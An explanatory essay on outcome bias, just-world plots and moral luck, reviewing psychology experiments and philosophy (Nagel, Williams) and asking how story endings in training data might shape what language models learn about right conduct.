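# Outcome bias and just-world plots as hazards in learning ethics from stories

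## What it means to learn right and wrong from stories

People learn part of their ethics from stories, including fables, scripture, novels, films and family stories. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from stories, because companies train them partly on fiction. Two features of stories could mislead both people and models. The first is the ending, which can seem to show who acted well. Psychologists call it outcome bias when someone rates a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the result gives no new information about the decision. The second is the just-world plot, common in stories, in which good characters end well and bad ones badly. Critics traditionally call this poetic justice.

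An invented case helps separate what a character does from how the story ends. A small passenger ferry is about to make an evening crossing with forty people aboard. Company rules require the captain to go below first and check that the hatches near the waterline are shut, which takes ten minutes. In two of the story's four versions she makes the check, and in the other two she skips it because the boat is running late.

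| | The boat arrives | The boat sinks |
|---|---|---|
| The captain makes the check | She finds a loose hatch and shuts it. The crossing is uneventful. | She finds a loose hatch and shuts it. An hour out, the hull strikes a drifting container that nobody could have seen in the dark. |
| The captain skips the check | A hatch is loose, but the sea stays flat. | A hatch is loose, a swell gets up that no forecast mentioned, and water pours in. |

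Across each row, the captain knows and does the same things. Only the container or the swell differs, and she controls neither.

Familiar stories mostly belong at the top left or the bottom right. The pig who takes the trouble to build with brick survives the wolf, while the pigs who make do with straw and sticks lose their houses. The ant stores food and eats in winter while the grasshopper goes hungry. In disaster films, the man who dismisses the engineer's warning seldom gets away with it. The other two cells have stories too. Oedipus leaves Corinth to avoid killing the man he believes is his father, and meets his real father on the road. Jack trades the family cow for a stranger's beans and ends up rich. But children hear much more about pigs and grasshoppers than about Oedipus, and bottom-left cases often don't make much of a story, as when a captain skips a check and arrives on time.

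Two real sailings show how an unsafe crossing can be overlooked when it ends safely. On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The disaster killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, published by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which was set up because of the disaster. A court of inquiry found the master, the chief officer, the assistant bosun and all levels of the company's management jointly at fault, according to Hansard (1987), the record of British parliamentary debates. In October 1983 another of the company's ferries, the Pride, had left Dover with both bow and stern doors open, apparently because its assistant bosun had slept through the call to stations. The Pride did not capsize, and its sailing survives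 as a detail in accounts of the Herald disaster, such as the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, written for a marine insurer's members.

If a learner only hears stories in which good conduct ends well and bad conduct ends badly, they can't tell from the stories whether the captain was praised for her conduct or for the outcome.

### Judging a decision and judging its result

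We can assess a choice ex ante, using what the person could know before the result came in, or ex post, using what everyone knows afterwards.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ferry sinks once in 100,000 crossings when the captain makes the check and once in 1,000 when she skips it, and that a sinking drowns twenty people on average. Each check then prevents about 0.02 deaths, or one death for every fifty checks. Fifty checks take the captain a little over eight hours. Given what she knows beforehand, the check is plainly worth making. It was also worth making on the night of the drifting container, because what people learned afterward does not change the information she had when she decided.

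Decision analysts treat it as elementary that a good decision can turn out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) take the quality of a decision to depend on the probabilities of the possible results and how desirable each would be, and they count anything learned only afterwards as irrelevant. They cite Edwards, who regarded a decision as a bet, to be judged by its stakes and odds. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of poker, where the right play is the one with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51 per cent. A player who follows this rule will lose many hands but come out ahead in the long run. Poker players use the word "resulting" disparagingly for calling a play bad because it lost.

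Results can still be good evidence about a decision that nobody saw. If half of all captains make the check, and an outsider hears only that a ferry has sunk, the odds on the figures above are a hundred to one that its captain skipped the check. The outsider would learn almost nothing from hearing of a safe arrival, since careless captains also arrive 999 times in 1,000. Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. They also accept that someone who repeatedly faces the same choice can learn the odds from the results, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives some idea of what is in it.

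The outcome of a story often can't help readers work out what a character did or how likely that outcome was. The narrator has already shown the captain going below, or staying on the bridge, so the sinking adds no information about what she did. It is also no evidence of how often ferries sink, because the author chose to sink this one.

Philosophers who write about moral luck ask a different question, whether the careless captain deserves more blame when her passengers drown. Many people think she does. One can agree and still hold that her decision was just as bad on the night the sea stayed calm.

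### Verdict, expectation and motive

A learner raised on stories in which careful captains arrive and careless ones sink might draw any of three lessons. These lessons are easy to confuse, and they cause different kinds of harm.

The verdict is a rule for judging acts: what she did was wrong because it ended badly. The rule fails in exactly the two cells that stories neglect. People who follow it will condemn the captain who shut the hatch and then hit the container, and clear the captain who was lucky with the weather. Baron and Hershey quote Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian and logician, who objected in 1662 to blaming people for bad effects that came about by chance. The acquittals may well do more harm, because there are so many of them. With the figures above, someone who judges by results will approve of 999 careless crossings in every 1,000, and the captain has no reason to change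 her habits until one ends badly. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, carries the advice to audit good results as closely as bad ones, because a shaky process that happens to succeed is the one most likely to be repeated next year. After the Pride sailed with its bow doors open, a company directive of July 1984 dealt with the safety of the doors before departure. But according to the UK P&I Club, no procedure existed in 1987 to confirm that anyone had closed them. The Pride's luck may not be the only reason, but a capsize in 1983 would surely have led to more than a directive.

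A verdict based on the ending also can't guide someone who has to act. While the captain stands on the quay deciding whether to go below, she can only judge by the odds, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. A learner who has only read verdicts off endings has had no practice at weighing odds.

The expectation that good conduct leads to good results is a belief about how the world works, and by itself it is not a view about right and wrong. It is a fairly reasonable rough generalisation, since safety checks do prevent sinkings and honest traders tend to keep their customers. It causes trouble when the learner holds it too firmly. Suppose a nurse asks a friend or a chatbot whether to report a fraud at her hospital. An adviser who has absorbed a few thousand plots in which honesty is rewarded will probably tell her to report it, which may be the right answer. But the adviser will also understate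 the chance that she loses her job, leaving her unprepared.

People who believe that good conduct is rewarded also tend to infer that someone who suffers a misfortune must have done something to deserve it. Arnauld noticed this as well, remarking that people are "ingenious in 'discovering' the defect of character" that would explain another's misfortune. When the careful captain's boat sinks, a learner who judges conduct by its outcome says that she acted wrongly. A learner who expects good conduct to be rewarded may agree that making the check was right, but conclude that she cannot have made it, or that she must have been drinking.

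The motive is a reason for acting well, which is that good conduct is rewarded. A learner could adopt this motive and still judge every act and forecast every result correctly. It could also hold the expectation without the motive, as people do who think that honesty is usually rewarded and would be honest anyway. The motive makes good conduct depend on the reward. A captain who makes the check only for what it brings her will sooner or later notice that skipping it almost never has bad consequences for her, and if the company's inspector retires, she will have no reason left to go below.

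This matters to companies that build language models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, expresses the hope that Claude's actions can flow from "a more basic commitment to goodness and wisdom". It also warns that values merely imposed from outside are likely to crack under pressure. Good behaviour that depends on a reward is not quite the same as imposed values, but it has a similar weakness, since it lasts only as long as the reward does.

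### How a language model meets stories

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the team shaping Claude's character, told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that developers should at the very least teach models to be good in the way that people teach people. People do this partly through stories. A model starts out with text, whereas a child also has some experience to compare with the stories. The child who hears about the careless captain also forgets to lock doors and runs across streets, and usually nothing bad happens.

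Training begins with predicting text, using a large network of adjustable numbers and an enormous collection of documents. Given the opening of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which only continues text.

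In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a small research model on 500 billion tokens of general web text (pretraining), then on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better material (midtraining). Collections like this include fiction. To make a version without discussion of AI, the researchers had to filter for science-fiction characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as well as for technical writing about AI.

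To predict a story well, a model has to learn how stories usually go. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that accurate prediction involves writing realistic dialogue and psychologically complex characters, so the network must learn to simulate the sort of person who appears in text. The same reasoning applies to plots. If most captains in the collection who skip a check meet with disaster, then "the captain skipped the check" should raise the probability the model assigns to a disaster. At that point the model has learned what to expect in sea stories, but not yet what to expect on real ferries. It has certainly not learned a moral view, since the training procedure scores the next word and has no separate score for whether the captain did right. The collection also holds accident reports, court judgments, statistics and philosophy, all of which treat carelessness differently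 from a fable.

Chat fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and then usually on comparisons between answers, often using human ratings. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferable. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers or its work on tasks and reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic has proposed that all this training mainly refines one character, the helpful Assistant, out of the many that the base model can already write. On that theory, the assistant comes partly from fiction, though Anthropic is unsure how complete the theory is.

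Some developers and researchers try to shape a model's conduct through story training, which is further training on fictional narratives, usually written by another model. It can come before or after chat fine-tuning. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models that were already working assistants. They had a model write a dialogue between two human characters and add narration around it, then trained the assistant to produce the finished text when a user asked for a story. These texts are 500 to 1,000 words long and have no clear plot, so they hardly have the kind of ending discussed here. By contrast, an author who writes about a character facing a hard choice and living with the consequences has to decide what those consequences are.

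Developers now deliberately train models on stories. Anthropic trains Claude partly on fiction about AIs that behave admirably, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* covers an experiment with 230,000 documents about fictional AIs making good choices. An ending added only to round off a plot could therefore teach a model something about conduct that nobody intended.

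## Outcome bias and how it is measured

A reader who thinks worse of the captain after her ferry sinks may be guessing at something the story left out, such as how the sky looked when she decided to sail, rather than showing outcome bias. To measure the bias, an experimenter has to give participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

Baron and Hershey sorted information by who has it. Actor Information is known only to the decision-maker, Judge Information only to the later judge, and Joint Information to both. A result is a fair clue to the quality of a decision only while some Actor Information is hidden from the judge, so Baron and Hershey gave their participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the odds, and then told them the result. They counted any effect of the result on participants' ratings of the decision as outcome bias.

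Stating the odds also helps to keep out hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He gave people short scenarios and asked how probable the various endings were. Some of them already knew the ending and had to estimate what people who didn't know it would say. Their estimates for that ending were higher than the probabilities uninformed people actually gave. Hindsight bias is a mistake about likelihood, but it can also distort judgments of conduct. If a ship sinks and the sinking then seems to have been likely all along, the decision to sail looks reckless. Outcome bias in the strict sense is judging a decision to be worse because it turned out badly, even when the judge has the right odds. Outside the laboratory, the effects of the two biases can easily add up.

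### The bypass operation

Later researchers have most closely reused the case of a 55-year-old man whose chest pain has made him give up a job he enjoys. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. Participants rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) through 0 (both options equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

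Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania worked through fifteen medical cases, with the matching versions spaced well apart. They gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the heart patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs, the successful version scored an average of 0.70 higher. But in 46 per cent of the comparisons a student gave both versions the same rating, and in 9 per cent the student rated the failure higher. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

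Participants might also have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, whatever the instructions said. Baron and Hershey had therefore included versions in which the patient, who would have no private medical knowledge, made the choice himself. The gap shrank but was still 0.48. In further studies using monetary gambles, participants thought better of a gambler's reasoning when the option he had turned down would have done badly. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, so they were failing to meet their own standard.

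Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants. They preregistered the study, publicly filing their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting any data. Each participant saw only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one on the death rate, before rating anything. The outcome effect was much larger than in 1988, as measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original effects for the bypass case ranged from 0.21 to 0.53, and the new ones from 0.77 to 1.1. Participants who said that outcomes should not count still showed an effect of 0.64, although the margin of error runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

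Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked Americans about 500 questions over four rounds to test whether language models can imitate particular people, and 2,058 participants finished every round. One question was a version of Baron and Hershey's, and each person again saw only one result. On the scale from −3 to 3, the mean rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. The effect recurred when the same people answered the question again some weeks later.

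Both averages are on the approving side of zero. On the original labels, the bad result moved the typical answer from nearly "correct, all things considered" to roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". That is a clear bias, but it is some way short of condemning the physician because his patient died. A reader who meets a careful character and a bad ending will probably judge the character less favourably but still approve.

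Baron and Hershey suggested three reasons why people do this. A bad result may draw attention to the arguments against a choice, so the 8 per cent risk of death seems larger once a patient has died. People may also treat luck as a personal quality, as though some decision-makers could sense what was coming. Baron and Hershey's main explanation was that people apply a useful rule too widely. Bad results often do come from bad decisions, but people also infer a bad decision when they already know everything they could learn from the result. They thought people might have learned this as a rigid rule from seeing others punished when reasonable decisions went wrong. People could see that happen repeatedly in stories, but the experiments didn't look at where the habit came from.

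### From a bad result to blame

People rarely know the odds of each outcome in stories and real accidents, so hindsight bias can affect their judgment. Kneer and Machery studied the effects of this bias in *No luck for moral luck*. In their main story, Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand by the tub, believes that he will, and leaves for five minutes. When she comes back, he has drowned. Other participants read about Beth, who does exactly the same and finds her son standing where she left him.

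With 566 participants, each of whom read one story, the ratings fell into a chain:

1. People who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, against 47 per cent among those who read that he was fine.
2. They agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely (5.72 against 5.18 on a seven-point scale). This is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence.
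3. They rated leaving the boy as more wrong (6.00 against 5.17) and thought that the mother deserved more punishment (4.60 against 3.15).

The two groups hardly differed over what the mother actually knew or believed. So readers of the sad version thought Anna should have foreseen the drowning, not that she had foreseen it and gone to the phone anyway. Once they knew the outcome, it seemed likely to happen.

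To check whether the steps are connected, the researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect disappears once the ratings in between are taken into account. In a second story, a toymaker uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead, and either three children die or nobody does. Ratings of probability and negligence accounted for the whole detectable effect of the deaths on wrongness and blame, but only part of the effect on punishment. People wanted to punish the toymaker more because of the deaths themselves, not only because the deaths made him seem more careless.

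Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found much the same in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In their story, a strawberry farmer named Ms Russel houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in earlier years, but this year she decides that no flood is coming and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low and the pickers enjoy their kitchens. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. The bad outcome raised ratings of negligence (d = 0.61), blame (d = 0.70) and deserved punishment (d = 1.18). The indirect effect through judged probability and negligence accounted for nearly all of the effect on blame and about a third of the effect on punishment.

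Mediation analysis can't prove which step comes first. The same people give all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who already wants to blame Ms Russel may rate a flood as more probable to justify blaming her. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues hold that a bad result usually makes people want to blame somebody, and that they then judge that person careless to support the blame.

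### One ending or both

Each participant in those experiments read only one ending. When Kneer and Machery showed 95 people both Anna and Beth, most of the outcome effect vanished. The two mothers got the same wrongness rating from 89 per cent of participants and the same blame rating from 87 per cent, but the same punishment rating from only 64 per cent. The toymaker story produced a similar pattern in a sample of 320. Most people also agreed with the general principle that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame, whatever happens afterwards by chance.

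Kneer and Machery conclude that the harsher view of Anna is a performance error, which people would correct on reflection by their own standards. They compare it to misreading "The old man the boat", which looks ungrammatical until the reader sees that "man" is the verb. Kneer and Skoczeń test this by showing people a flooded farmer and a dry one side by side. People who really believed that a flood makes the earlier risk greater would give the flooded farmer a higher probability. About four in five gave the two farmers the same probability, to within five points out of a hundred. By this test, the outcome's effect on probability and negligence is a bias, and its effect on blame probably is too. Many people do endorse extra punishment on reflection, but less than they give when they see one case alone.

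The test is open to doubt because a participant who sees two identical farmers in a row can tell what the experiment is about and may give matching answers just to be consistent. Baron and Hershey found that their students repeated ratings they remembered, and regarded this as a nuisance that shrank the effect they were looking for. Matching ratings could also come from reflection, and the ratings alone don't distinguish the two. Nor would a majority view among participants settle the philosophers' dispute about whether luck should affect blame. Still, people seldom get to compare an accident with the version in which nothing happened, and neither do readers of most stories, which have only one ending.

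Kneer and Skoczeń then tested three ways of reducing the effect in people who saw only one real ending. Some participants estimated the chance of a flood before learning what happened. Others read both possible endings and then learned which one had occurred. A third group read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5 per cent. The table gives the remaining outcome effect as Cohen's d, with the plain version and the side-by-side comparison for reference.

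| What participants read about Ms Russel | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both endings, as two farmers side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk beforehand | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings, then the real one | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, plus the expert's 5 per cent | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk beforehand did little. After learning of the flood, people revised the figure they had written down a minute earlier. In a parallel set of experiments, about a driver who speeds through a usually empty junction, estimating first didn't reduce the effect on blame. Reading both possible endings worked much better. It left no reliable effect on probability or negligence, and it roughly halved the effect on blame compared with a fresh group who read one ending (from 0.94 to 0.48). In the driving story it removed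 the effect on blame. The expert's figure also brought the negligence ratings for the lucky and unlucky farmer close together.

Even so, more than half of the participants who had just read the expert's estimate of 5 per cent gave a higher number when asked for the objective chance of a flood. This slightly complicates the bypass studies, because people told that 8 per cent of patients die may no longer believe it after reading about a death. Some of what looks like pure outcome bias may therefore be hindsight bias. Explaining hindsight bias to participants doesn't seem to reduce it either; Kneer and Skoczeń mention an earlier attempt that failed.

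### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Punishment is repeatedly the exception, and Fiery Cushman has given the best-known explanation. In experiments published in 2008, Cushman varied what a character wanted, what she believed would happen and what did happen. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class and either burns her partner's hand or doesn't. People judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the character wanted and expected harm. When they judged how much blame and punishment she deserved, they also gave heavy weight to whether anyone got hurt.

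Cushman and his colleagues explain this with two mental processes. In one, people consider the character's state of mind, and this process alone drives judgments of wrongness. In the other, they start from the harm and identify who caused it, which influences blame and punishment. The model fits some familiar reactions. In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) point out that people consider a failed attempt to hurt someone just as wrong as a successful one. Most people may think that someone who causes harm purely by accident did nothing wrong, yet still assign them some blame.

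Researchers disagree about whether judgments of blame follow the same pattern as judgments of wrongness or of punishment. In the studies of Anna, the toymaker and Ms Russel, blame followed the same pattern as wrongness, and only punishment differed. Kupfer and colleagues report those studies, but their summary still groups blame with punishment, as Cushman did. The wording of the questions may explain the disagreement. Cushman asked how much blame a character deserves, which participants can easily take to mean blame for the burnt hand. The later studies asked how blameworthy the character was for what she did. A careless captain whose ferry arrives safely is blameworthy for skipping the check, but she can't be blamed for a sinking that didn't happen. Both answers are sensible, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone judges by results needs to specify which kind of blame the question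 is about.

Baron and Hershey accepted that punishing worse consequences more severely makes sense as a general policy, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and the damage gives some indication of how careless they were. So they asked about the quality of thinking and avoided words like "responsible", which earlier studies of accidents had used.

### Outcome or negligence?

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, argue that researchers have attributed to outcomes an influence that is really due to negligence. In most experiments, researchers vary what the character intended and what happened, but don't specify how much care she took. Participants have to infer this, and they tend to assume that someone who causes an accident was careless, and more careless the worse the accident. Cushman's participants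 never learned whether Jenny took any precautions, so when her partner got burned, they could reasonably suppose that she hadn't offered him welding gloves.

To test this, Nobes and colleagues returned to a story that psychologists had been using since the 1980s. Peter Garmess comes home early and hears loud noises upstairs. He knows that his wife and daughter are away. He fetches a weapon, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and immediately strikes or fires, killing a man named Lawrence Drake. For half of the 300 participants, most of them British, Drake was a burglar with a prison record. For the other half, he was the daughter's boyfriend, who had come with her keys to collect some of her things. The weapon was either a baseball bat or a gun. The researchers assumed that keeping and using a gun was more negligent.

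On scales from 0 to 10, people who read that Garmess killed the boyfriend rated him about two points higher for punishment, 1.8 points higher for wrongness and 1.1 points higher for blame. Perceived negligence accounted for nearly all of these differences. Of the two extra points of punishment, 1.66 were associated with seeing Garmess as more careless, and the remaining direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For blame, the direct effect reversed, so that among people who thought him equally negligent, those who read about the boyfriend blamed him slightly less.

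This supports the claim that negligence matters, but outcomes matter too. The weapon, which was meant to vary Garmess's carelessness, explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in how negligent people thought he was. The dead man's identity explained about 19 per cent, although Garmess had no way of knowing it when he opened the door. The outcome therefore still influenced how people judged him, by changing how negligent he seemed.

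Nobes and colleagues accept that the result changes the negligence rating, but deny that this has to be a mistake. Readers who are told that Drake was a burglar have no reason to think he might have been anyone else. Those who are told he was the boyfriend realize that an innocent person could have been in the room, and that Garmess could have called out first. They have learned something about the situation and revise their judgment accordingly. The paper calls this "reasoned re-evaluation with the benefit of hindsight". It also offers another reading of the side-by-side experiments, in which showing people both endings alerts all of them to the same possibilities. If so, the gap would close whether the original effect was an error or a sensible revision.

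The argument is persuasive about Garmess, because that story contains a real surprise. It is less persuasive about the bypass operation. Participants know from the start that 8 per cent of patients die, so one patient's death doesn't reveal a possibility they had overlooked, yet the outcome effect is still large. The Ms Russel case is somewhere in between. Readers know that the river has flooded before, but they have no figure for the risk until an expert gives one, so a flood might reasonably raise their estimate a little. Even when they had the expert's figure, they still blamed the unlucky farmer a little more. Some of the outcome effect in ordinary vignettes may well be sensible inference, but some of it remains when there is little or nothing left to infer.

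A second experiment, with 241 participants, sharpened both contrasts. Drake the burglar now ran off unharmed, and in one version Garmess had no weapon and startled Drake into falling down the stairs by calling out. On the 0 to 10 scale, participants rated Garmess's negligence at 1.3 when he was unarmed, 5.1 with the bat and 7.0 with the gun. When he was unarmed, the boyfriend's death made no reliable difference to punishment, blame or wrongness, though an earlier study by Alicke's group had found slightly more blame even in that case. The experiment also counts against Alicke's view that people blame first and judge negligence afterwards, since changing what Garmess carried changed the judgments even when the ending was the same. It doesn't rule out that blame also has some influence on judgments of negligence.

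When Garmess was armed, most people wanted to punish him severely only if he had been negligent and someone had died. If he was careless but hurt nobody, they still judged him careless and blameworthy but gave him little or no punishment. Nobes and Martin found the same pattern in 2022 with a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid two children, 80 per cent of participants wanted to send her to jail, compared with 3 per cent when it hid some sticks. Luck in these cases mostly benefits people who took a risk and caused no harm.

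A story that clearly shows one ferry captain being careful should protect her from most of the blame if the ship sinks, although the bypass results suggest that readers will still think a little less of her decision to sail. Readers will assign almost no punishment to the other captain, who skips the check and arrives safely, even if they can see that she was careless.

### Who relies most on results

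How much outcomes affect moral judgment varies with age and circumstances. According to Kupfer and colleagues, children of about three often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five they are less likely to call an accident naughty, but until about seven their judgments about punishment still depend on the damage. Failure to understand intentions is only part of the difficulty, because young children often judge by results even when they know that nobody meant any harm. They may think that people should be careful. From about sixty onwards, adults become harsher about accidents again and infer more negligence.

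Adults who are doing a second task, such as holding information in memory, also judge accidental harm more severely. They can still say that it was an accident, but they give the innocent intention less weight. Kupfer and colleagues take this as a sign that considering someone's state of mind takes effort, and that people make the effort when they expect it to be worthwhile. They also note that most of these experiments use short, plain vignettes in which the character's thoughts are easy to make out. Thoughts are often harder to make out in real wrongdoing, and they expect people to rely more on results there.

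Nearly all of this research concerns harm, but praise seems to work differently from blame. People excuse a character for a harmful result she couldn't control, but they don't withhold praise to the same degree for a helpful result she couldn't control. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this is because a person who blames wrongly may face retaliation, while misplaced praise does little damage. This difference would help explain why audiences are so forgiving of Jack's decision to trade a cow for beans, which turns out well by luck.

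## Moral luck and whether outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey called it a bias when people thought less of a physician's decision because his patient died. It is harder to say whether outcomes should affect blame. Many people think that a careless captain whose passengers drown deserves more blame than an equally careless captain who arrives safely, and many philosophers agree. If they are right, a story in which the drownings add to the captain's blame isn't misleading.

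Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase and expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms. He and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in papers in the 1970s, and philosophers have been responding to them since.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. A child runs into the road, the driver can't stop in time, and the child dies. Compare him with a second driver who has neglected his brakes for just as long but never has to stop suddenly. Three claims about the two men each look reasonable:

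1. We can morally assess people only for what is within their control.
2. Neither driver controlled whether a child ran into the road.
3. The driver who killed the child is more to blame than the other.

The first claim, the control principle, implies that two people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in things beyond their control. The second claim is that the drivers differ only in such things, so the first two claims together imply that the third is false. Hardly anyone would say that the drivers controlled the child, so people who want to keep the third claim have to give up or weaken the control principle and accept resultant moral luck.

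The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives an everyday reason to believe the control principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. Kant held a strong version of the same idea. He thought that a good will would still shine like a jewel even if bad luck kept it from achieving anything.

Nagel found the third claim just as hard to give up. The driver who hurts nobody would blame himself only slightly for neglecting his brakes. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she rushes back upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Because she can judge this before she learns what happened, Nagel did not think the judgment could be a passing reaction to the shock.

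Nagel suggested that in cases of negligence, people seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the result. This can only be a rough description, because it would assign no blame to a careless driver who hurts nobody. But if the fault is zero, so is the product, however terrible the result. That fits Nagel's view that a driver with sound brakes who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel dreadful but has nothing to reproach himself for.

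Lawyers also disagree about whether results should affect punishment. In the United States, attempted murder usually carries a lighter sentence than murder, even if the bullet missed only because the victim tripped. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, sets the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why an equally wicked and dangerous criminal should get a lighter punishment because the harm happened not to occur.

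Nagel thought that luck affects much more than results. People are also lucky or unlucky in their temperament (constitutive luck), in the situations they face (circumstantial luck) and in the earlier causes of what they do (causal luck). In one of his examples, a man who left Germany on business in 1930 lives harmlessly in Argentina, but might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Nagel argued that if we set aside everything luck has influenced, nobody is left to praise or blame, and he offered no solution. Rudy Hiller (2016) answers in *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* that the paradox arises only because Nagel assumes that responsibility requires total control. A story's ending is a matter of resultant luck, but the other kinds matter to the argument because it is hard to reject resultant luck while accepting the others.

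### Gauguin and the faultless driver

Williams's paper, reprinted on the website Information Philosopher, centers on a painter he called Gauguin, though he didn't claim to follow the real man's life. This Gauguin cares about the people who depend on him and knows that life will be grim for them if he leaves, but he leaves anyway to find out whether he can be a great painter. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so nobody can tell when Gauguin leaves whether he is justified.

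Williams thought that failure would prove Gauguin wrong only if he got to paint and lacked the talent. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him from ever painting again, he would have abandoned his family for nothing, but he would never find out whether he was wrong to go. Williams called the injury extrinsic bad luck and the lack of talent intrinsic. Even on Williams's view, then, a story that ended with Gauguin's hand crushed in a storm would not show that he had chosen badly.

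Nagel doubted that Gauguin's case involved moral luck. If success could morally justify him, he argued, Gauguin could say beforehand that leaving would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he didn't. Nagel thought Gauguin's later feelings about his decision might be deep without being moral. Williams admitted that even a successful Gauguin could not expect his family to accept his justification. But he thought people can have a fair complaint about a decision that was justified overall, as often happens in politics. In a 1993 postscript, he moved closer to Nagel and allowed that morality, strictly understood, has no room for luck, though he thought this made morality less important than people suppose. Readers still disagree about Williams's original argument, and *Gauguin's Lucky Escape* calls his essay "famous but misunderstood".

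Nagel accepted that results can justify some political gambles. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. Nagel wrote that they would have been heroes if they had succeeded, but because they failed, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. He also recognized the objection that it seems more rational to ignore the outcome and judge the officers by the odds they faced.

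Williams's other example is a lorry driver who, unlike Nagel's, did nothing wrong before he killed a child. He will feel something that a passenger beside him in the cab will not, which Williams called agent-regret. People will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted the comfort too readily. Williams thought agent-regret often leads people to try to make amends. If the driver felt at ease on hearing that an insurance company had compensated the family, Williams would say he was regarding the death much as an outsider would.

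The lorry driver can feel agent-regret without thinking he is to blame, so the feeling is compatible with the control principle. Opponents of moral luck can therefore use agent-regret to explain why people react so strongly to harm.

### The case against resultant moral luck

Some defenders of the control principle argue that results matter only as evidence of fault. Observers rarely know how determined a would-be murderer was, and killing his victim is some evidence that he meant to. On this view, people treat the successful and unsuccessful gunman differently because they know different things about them. The experiments on Anna and the toymaker give this view some support, since judgments of negligence accounted for much of the extra blame.

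This may explain much of everyday blame, but not all of it. In Nagel's example, we already know both drivers neglected their brakes to the same degree, so anyone who still thinks the first driver is more to blame isn't inferring anything about his carelessness. Some participants still punished Anna and Beth differently when they saw both cases.

Michael Zimmerman gives an answer that doesn't depend on what observers know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes between the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, and its degree, which is how much blame she deserves. Both drivers are responsible for their brakes, and the first is also responsible for a death, but Zimmerman holds that they are equally to blame. He can therefore admit that only one of them killed a child without accepting that luck made that man worse.

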